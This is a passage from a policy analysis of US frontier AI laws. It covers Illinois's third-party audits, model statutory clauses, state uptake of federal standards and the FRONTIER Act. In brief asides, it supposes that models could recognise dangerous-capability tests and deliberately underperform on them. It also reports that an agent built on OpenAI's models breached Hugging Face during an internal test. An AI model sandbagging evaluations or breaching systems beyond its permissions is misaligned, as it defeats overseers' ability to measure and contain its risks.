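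But disclosures are useful evidence only if outsiders can compare and check them. OpenAI's tiers, Google's capability levels and Meta's risk levels measure different things, so nobody can compare them to see which company is the most cautious. Old versions of a framework can disappear. Above all, later rules will need evidence of what companies do, and a framework is only evidence of what they promise. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation finds that the law provides no systematic way to do so. Both descriptions are fair, because the state receives incident reports and risk summaries and can sue, but no official or auditor has to visit a developer and compare its records with its framework.

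### The Illinois audit

Illinois chose to fill this gap. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's Act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. That section also requires developers to publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of internal risks, and it bans false statements, so the audit covers those rules too. The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, which is in another section, but the auditor could still check whether the developer had handled an incident as its framework promised.

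The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its duties. The auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough or its models are safe, so a developer with a vague framework would have an easy audit.

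Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Few organisations have such experts, and some of those may already test models for the developers. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a testing contract would disqualify these organisations.

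The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire the same one every year. The experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat suggests that this arrangement can affect what auditors report. Illinois has banned the crudest incentive, a fee that depends on the verdict, but an auditor may still want to please the developer to win next year's contract.

Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Those limits make sense for documents about biological weapons or network security, but they could make it hard for an auditor to keep the evidence behind a critical finding.

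Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act is unclear about whether officials can see the full report. One clause gives them access to the report "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from public-records requests. If they could see only the redacted copy, the developer would control much of the evidence available to the attorney general, who might sue it, though the attorney general could presumably demand the full report in court.

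Useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to have it audited begin on the same day.

### Are there any "generally accepted" standards for such an audit?

The Act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects that no generally accepted standards exist for audits of this kind. The phrase has a settled meaning in financial auditing because professional bodies and regulators have spent decades writing the standards and disciplining auditors who ignore them, which nobody has done for frontier AI safety.

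Much of the Illinois audit could go ahead without them. The auditor will mostly have to answer factual questions, such as whether the developer ran a promised test and whether it did so before release. Accountants already have general standards for checking whether a company has met a stated requirement, and they apply them to security controls in SOC 2 audits like the ones OpenAI cites. ISO has similar guidance for auditing management systems. Both cover how to plan an audit, choose samples, gather evidence and report the result, and most of that is the same for an AI company as for a bank.

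NetChoice has a better case where the auditor must use judgement. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer that finished nine of ten promised tests had "substantially" complied, or whether a safety chief who can delay a launch but not cancel it has enough power. A careless developer could look for the more lenient auditor, and even a careful developer might worry that the attorney general would later reject its auditor's methods. Failing to have an audit "as required" carries a penalty.

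This is a reason to write standards for the auditors before 2028, not a reason to have no audits. It also, perhaps unintentionally, supports naming a standard in the law. The obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It would help with the routine parts of an audit, but it would not help an auditor judge whether a test for biological-weapons risk was any good.

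### One failure and two audits

Suppose in 2028 Fenwick AI, the invented company from earlier examples, has promised in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological-weapons risks before release. It also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which now covers all its model development. In June a competitor is about to launch a new model, so Fenwick releases Fenwick 6 with the outside tests half finished. Fenwick states in its transparency report that it followed its framework.

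The Illinois auditor would start from Fenwick's promise and could find the problem just by comparing the date of the experts' final report with the release date. The problem is almost certainly a material deviation. Fenwick could redact details of the tests to protect public safety, but it would struggle to justify hiding that they were late. The public would therefore learn of the failure, though perhaps not until many months after the release. The attorney general could then seek penalties for breaking the framework and for the false statement about it.

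The ISO/IEC 42001 auditors would find the same failure only if Fenwick had also written the outside tests into its management system and Fenwick 6 was among the releases they sampled. They would then record a nonconformity and expect Fenwick to correct it. Customers would still see a valid certificate unless Fenwick failed to make the correction.

| | Illinois audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit |
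|---|---|---|
| Would the auditor look for the tests? | Yes, because the framework promises them | Only if they are part of the management system and the auditor samples that release |
| Who would learn of the failure? | The public and the state, through a redacted report | Normally only Fenwick and the certification body |
| What could follow? | Civil penalties | A correction, or suspension of the certificate if Fenwick does not make one |
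| Must Fenwick find and fix the cause? | The auditor recommends improvements, but the Act does not require Fenwick to adopt them | Yes, under clause 10 |

The ISO audit is better in one respect, because Fenwick would have to find out why its managers could release a model before the tests were complete, and change its procedures to prevent it from happening again. Under the Illinois Act, Fenwick could pay the fine without acting on the recommendations, although a repeat violation could bring a larger fine.

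Now suppose Fenwick had seen the problem coming. In May, it changes its framework to promise outside tests "where practicable" and publishes the new version with a paragraph about the pace of competition. Fenwick 6 still goes on sale in June with its tests half finished. The Illinois auditor would probably report that Fenwick had complied, and the ISO auditors would find that the right manager had approved the change.

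## How else can a statute use standards, and what does each way cost?

A frontier AI law can use standards in at least five workable ways, ranging from making one published standard compulsory to having an agency write minimum requirements and borrow from standards as they improve. Each does well on some tests and badly on others. The three existing state laws also leave room for federal standards that may come later.

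### Five model clauses

The clauses below are invented, and their wording avoids the main problems that courts and earlier bills ran into. "The Department" means whichever agency enforces the law. The first is a fixed mandate:

> A large frontier developer shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in developing, releasing and internally using every frontier model. The Department may by regulation replace that edition with a later one after public comment.

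This clause specifies an edition and requires conformity rather than a certificate that might lapse. It also sets the scope, so a developer can't leave out the division that trains its next model, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

A safe harbour needs two parts:

> A large frontier developer shall take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from its frontier models. If the developer proves that it conformed to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for the model concerned, a court shall presume that the developer took reasonable care. The Attorney General may rebut the presumption.

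The duty in the first sentence is essential because the California, New York and Illinois laws impose no duty of care. A presumption of reasonable care added to one of those laws on its own would have almost nothing to apply to. Unlike Colorado's repealed defence, the presumption does not require the developer to have found and cured its own violation.

The third design is a protocol with listed contents, shortened here from the state laws:

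> A large frontier developer shall write, publish and comply with a protocol that describes its capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to each threshold, and how it protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents.

A legislature could keep that clause and add a duty to name standards and explain departures:

> The protocol shall list every published standard that the developer follows, with the edition, the parts it applies and the models they cover. If the developer does not fully follow a standard on the Department's list, it shall explain why and describe what it does instead.

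Companies listed in London report on Britain's corporate governance code in a similar way, known as "comply or explain". Without the Department's list, a developer that named no standards would have nothing to explain. Nobody has to follow the standards on the list, so the Department could add new editions without handing lawmaking power to a private committee.

Finally, the legislature could tell an agency to set legal minimums:

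> The Department shall by regulation set minimum requirements for protocols, including tests that every large frontier developer must run and safeguards it must have in place before release. After public comment, the Department may adopt all or part of a specified edition of a published standard. The Department shall review the regulations every year.

As in the European model, a public body would check a standard before it gains legal effect. But the agency's minimums would bind every large developer, whereas a European company may comply in another way.

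The ratings in this table are judgements, and they assume that the fixed mandate and the safe harbour both use ISO/IEC 42001.

| Test | Fixed mandate | Safe harbour | Listed protocol | Protocol with explanations | Agency minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability between firms | Good on management, poor on danger | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good, if the agency sets common tests |
| Speed of updating | Slow | Slow | Fast | Fast | Moderate |
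| Room for better methods | Wide | Wide | Wide | Wide | Depends on the rules |
| Cost to a new entrant | Moderate | Low, since it is optional | Moderate | Moderate | Potentially high |
| Ease of enforcement | Good for procedures | Fair | Depends on the firm's wording | Slightly better | Good |
| Risk that industry writes the rule | Moderate | Moderate | High | High, but easier to see | Moderate |
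| Risk of paperwork without safety | High | High | High | High | Lower, if the rules test models |

### Can outsiders compare two companies?

Suppose Fenwick AI, the invented company from earlier examples, and a rival, Calder Labs, both find that their newest models give novices some help with biological weapons. Fenwick delays its release and Calder doesn't. Under the fixed mandate, both could conform fully to ISO/IEC 42001, because each applied its own limit correctly. Under a listed protocol, the public could read both limits, but the companies may have measured the danger with different tests. Under the duty to explain, the companies would disclose that Fenwick follows, say, NIST's guidance on misuse and Calder doesn't. Only the agency could make both companies run the same test.

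Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for common requirements. It wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards, which could include minimum safety measures based on the industry's own best commitments.

Companies generally want more freedom. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry approaches and found that the two with the lightest requirements were Anthropic's 2025 proposal and the commitments that 20 AI companies signed around the 2024 Seoul summit. CSIS thinks companies want to make decisions that suit their own products and business models, and does not conclude that they want less safety. This is a good argument against requiring identical safeguards, since a model that only vetted laboratories can use needs different protections from a public chatbot. It is a weaker argument against a common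 test, from which the public could learn how dangerous each model is before any safeguards are added.

### Who can change the rules fastest?

*Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Suppose researchers discover that models can recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly on it. Fenwick could add a countermeasure to its protocol that week. An agency would probably need months to propose a rule, take comments and publish the final version, and a new ISO standard usually takes about three years.

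The fixed mandate copes with new discoveries better than those three years suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no tests that a discovery could make obsolete. A conscientious developer could update its methods without waiting for a new edition, but the standard would not require a less careful developer to do so.

Another problem with protocol laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that only the legislature can update the statute's definitions and its list of what a protocol must contain, even though companies can update their protocols quickly. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could make such changes fairly easily, but Congress might take years even if most members agreed. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers, what their protocols must contain and which incidents they must report.

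These two arguments are compatible. AEI's is strongest against a statute that prescribes particular techniques, and the advocacy group's against a federal statute that only Congress can change. Letting an agency set the minimums is a compromise between them, though the agency can also fall behind if it lacks staff or political support.

### Better methods and new companies

A safe harbour may discourage better methods, even though it seems to offer the most freedom by letting a developer ignore the standard altogether. The developer's lawyers may prefer the protected method even when its engineers have found a better one. A safe harbour for ISO/IEC 42001 would do little harm in this way because that standard leaves the technical method open. A safe harbour for a detailed testing standard could do much more harm, since a developer that replaced an outdated test with a new one might lose its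 protection. The Attorney General's power to rebut the presumption reduces this risk by making the old test a less reliable defence.

Safety advocates object to letting each company decide what its protocol contains, mainly because companies with worse methods get the same freedom as those with better ones. An agency could leave room for better methods and still exclude inadequate ones by setting a minimum result and accepting any method that achieves it, but only if the agency can measure that result.

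The usual argument about cost comes from trade groups. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December that inconsistent state requirements could be especially expensive for smaller businesses, and that some might withdraw services from certain states. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging what one more duty would cost a few frontier developers.

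The main duties in the state laws apply only to large frontier developers, which could afford an ISO audit. A fixed mandate would still slightly favour established companies, because Anthropic already has a certificate and a newcomer would have to build a management system while trying to catch up.

A published standard can help a newcomer with a small safety team, which could follow ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause instead of inventing its own governance. Under a protocol law, the company must write its own thresholds, which is harder and probably more expensive, although it can borrow from those its competitors have published. Agency minimums could cost the most if they required extensive testing before each release.

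### Enforcement and industry influence

A law is easiest to enforce when it contains a definite requirement. Under the fixed mandate, the state could prove a violation by showing that Fenwick skipped a risk assessment. To use a safe harbour, Fenwick would have to prove that it conformed to the standard, but if it couldn't, the state would still have to prove that it had been careless. Under a protocol law, enforcement would depend on how firmly Fenwick worded its promises. The duty to explain would add a few definite statements, such as which parts of a standard Fenwick applies to which models, and the state could penalise false ones. An agency could write its minimum requirements so that they are easy to enforce.

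Any of the five designs would need someone to check compliance. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, argues that more powerful models are harder to oversee. The trade groups complain about missing audit standards and fines for paperwork errors, but these are better reasons to write the standards and let companies correct small mistakes than to have no audits.

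Industry could end up writing the rules under any design. Under a protocol law, each developer openly writes its own. Companies also send experts to ISO committees and lobby agencies. Defenders of industry's role, including the Carnegie Endowment's researchers on SB 53, point out that developers have most of the technical knowledge. A regulator that excluded them would probably write worse tests.

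*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, finds that the proposal specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the methods for measuring danger, the definitions of thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. The institute concludes that policymakers would have to build most of what the system needed to work. If Congress enacted the detailed parts first, companies would escape state law immediately, but the federal rules meant to replace it might take years.

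Agency minimums at least create a public record, because the agency has to publish a draft, take comments and explain its decision. Outsiders can then see what a company asked for. ISO committees usually work in private, and so does Fenwick when it drafts its protocol.

### Paperwork without safety

A company can have an ISO certificate or a vaguely worded protocol without being any safer. The duty to explain carries a similar risk, because a company could write "not suited to our models" beside every standard and repeat the phrase each year. The Department would need explicit authority to reject an explanation that gave no reason.

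Supporters of standards can cite evidence that certification reduced workplace injuries, and supporters of protocol laws can cite the scrutiny that weak published promises attract. Either approach works only if someone outside the company reads the documents and has the power to act on them.

Of the five designs, only agency minimums could directly require a safer result. The agency could, for example, bar the release of a model that still gave novices substantial help with a pathogen despite the developer's safeguards. But it would need a good test for this and the political will to apply it to a valuable product. If it had neither, it might just require forms, and this design would produce the same paperwork as the others at greater expense.

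### How the states accept federal standards

New York and Illinois have clauses like California's, though the three differ in scope. Under each, a developer can opt in to a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a state agency has designated. A developer that opts in violates state law if it then fails to follow that text.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the federal text? | Office of Emergency Services | The office that implements the RAISE Act | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the Attorney General |
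| Must it designate one? | No | No; it may do so by regulation | Yes; it "shall" do so on its website |
| Which state duties can the text replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any duty in the Act that the text matches |
| Must the text require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois clause is the broadest. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes it as covering frameworks, audits and incident reports. The enacted text goes slightly further, because a developer that meets the federal standard counts as complying with "this Act" rather than with particular sections. But the developer counts as complying only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. If that standard did not require transparency reports, for instance, the developer would presumably still have to publish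 them under Illinois law.

In return, Illinois sets stricter conditions. The Illinois General Assembly requires the federal text to meet all four of these:

1. Its rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
2. It need not require reports to Illinois itself.
3. It aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act.
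4. It requires large developers to have independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, under rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

The second condition is really a concession, and it could leave Illinois poorly informed. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer that reports under a federal standard to send the state a copy at the same time. The Illinois clause has no such requirement, so state officials might first hear of an incident from the news.

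These clauses may also help the state laws survive. Even if Congress doesn't expressly override a state law, a court can strike it down for conflicting with a federal one. This is called implied pre-emption. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses make it less likely, because a state can accept the new federal rules without amending its own statute. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly overrode the state laws.

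None of the states could use these clauses to accept ISO/IEC 42001 directly, because it isn't a federal document. A state could accept a federal regulation that adopted the standard, provided the regulation met the other conditions.

### Could either NIST text qualify?

The NIST AI RMF would almost certainly fail in all three states. It encourages organisations to identify incidents and share information about them, but it sets no deadline for telling a government agency. New York requires a report within 72 hours, and a general recommendation to share information is not substantially equivalent to that. The framework also fails Illinois's additional audit condition because it accepts in-house experts as assessors.

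The October 2026 incident practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA come closer. They deal with models that act without instruction, one of the dangers the state laws cover, and they recommend independent auditors. But they don't cover misuse by people. If a customer used Fenwick's model to make a chemical weapon and the attack killed 60 people, the state laws would require Fenwick to report it, but the practices would not cover it, even if their reporting deadline were shorter than the states'.

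The practices are also voluntary, whereas the Illinois Act calls for a document that "requires" audits. A developer could reasonably reply that the Act expressly allows guidance documents, which rarely require anything, so "requires" must refer to whatever a company has to do to follow the guidance. Even then, the practices would have to call for audits as demanding as Illinois's, covering risk assessments and incident reporting. A general recommendation to use auditors is probably not enough.

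Illinois may therefore have given its agency an impossible task. The agency "shall" designate at least one federal text, but neither obvious candidate qualifies. A court would be unlikely to order the agency to approve an unsuitable document, so the list will probably remain empty until Congress or a federal agency acts.

Suppose NIST later expands the practices to cover every type of incident and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and New York designates them. Fenwick declares that it will follow them and then reports a serious incident after 80 hours. No federal law punishes the delay, because the practices remain voluntary, but New York could seek a penalty.

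### Federal bills for agency-set standards

In March 2026, the White House told Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan mostly followed this approach. It would have given the NIST centre then called CAISI $100 million a year for three years and directed it to develop voluntary guidelines, as MeriTalk reported in *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

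Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue binding minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The House text lists subjects the regulations must address, including thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but doesn't specify how strict the requirements must be. The Under Secretary could require a common test for biological-weapons risk, or could do little more than restate the listed subjects.

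The bill divides developers by size, using figures for the preceding three years:

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published framework and a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

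A new company that had spent $1.2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under this bill, but not under the state laws, which set the threshold at $500 million in a single year. The bill would therefore cover some well-funded new companies that the state laws exempt from their main duties.

Unlike the Illinois auditor, the licensed verifier would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It would report at least every six months. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This does test safety, but in an odd way, because a model that might speed up drug discovery could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful model. The verifier would also have to weigh two quantities that nobody can measure well.

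Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods for the Under Secretary's approval. That leaves room for better methods, and the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. But two developers with different verifiers might face different tests, which would make the developers harder to compare. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This may attract more firms, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

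Enforcement would be stronger than under state laws. Each day of a continuing violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that broke its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised SB 53 for lacking such an emergency power.

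The group called for a law that an agency can update, and the bill only partly provides one. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

The FRONTIER Act's rules would probably satisfy most of the Illinois conditions for a federal substitute. The bill has the same 72-hour reporting deadline and a broader definition of an incident, which includes any theft of model weights, even if nobody gets hurt. It is less certain to meet the audit condition, because that condition requires a federal audit that covers incident reporting, while the bill's yearly audit covers compliance with the developer's framework. But the audit that Illinois itself requires doesn't cover incident reports to the state either,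 so the agency could reasonably treat the two audits as equivalent.

### Other proposals and the state of play

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. It covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

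Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had earlier proposed requiring companies to have their most powerful models tested by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Some developers now accept a version of this idea. Anthropic's 2026 proposal is a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic's 2025 proposal was considerably lighter and focused on disclosure.

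The administration has so far preferred agreements with companies. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP reports that the accord did not rule out regulation, but that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, had wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to work through the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte then hoped for a November hearing and perhaps a December floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan had still not released the text of her "floor preemption"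 proposal. Lieu still wanted Congress to pass his shutdown bill before the session ended, and was drafting another on testing, audits and disclosure.

Requiring frameworks has support in both parties. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president. Given the majorities that Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto with all members voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.
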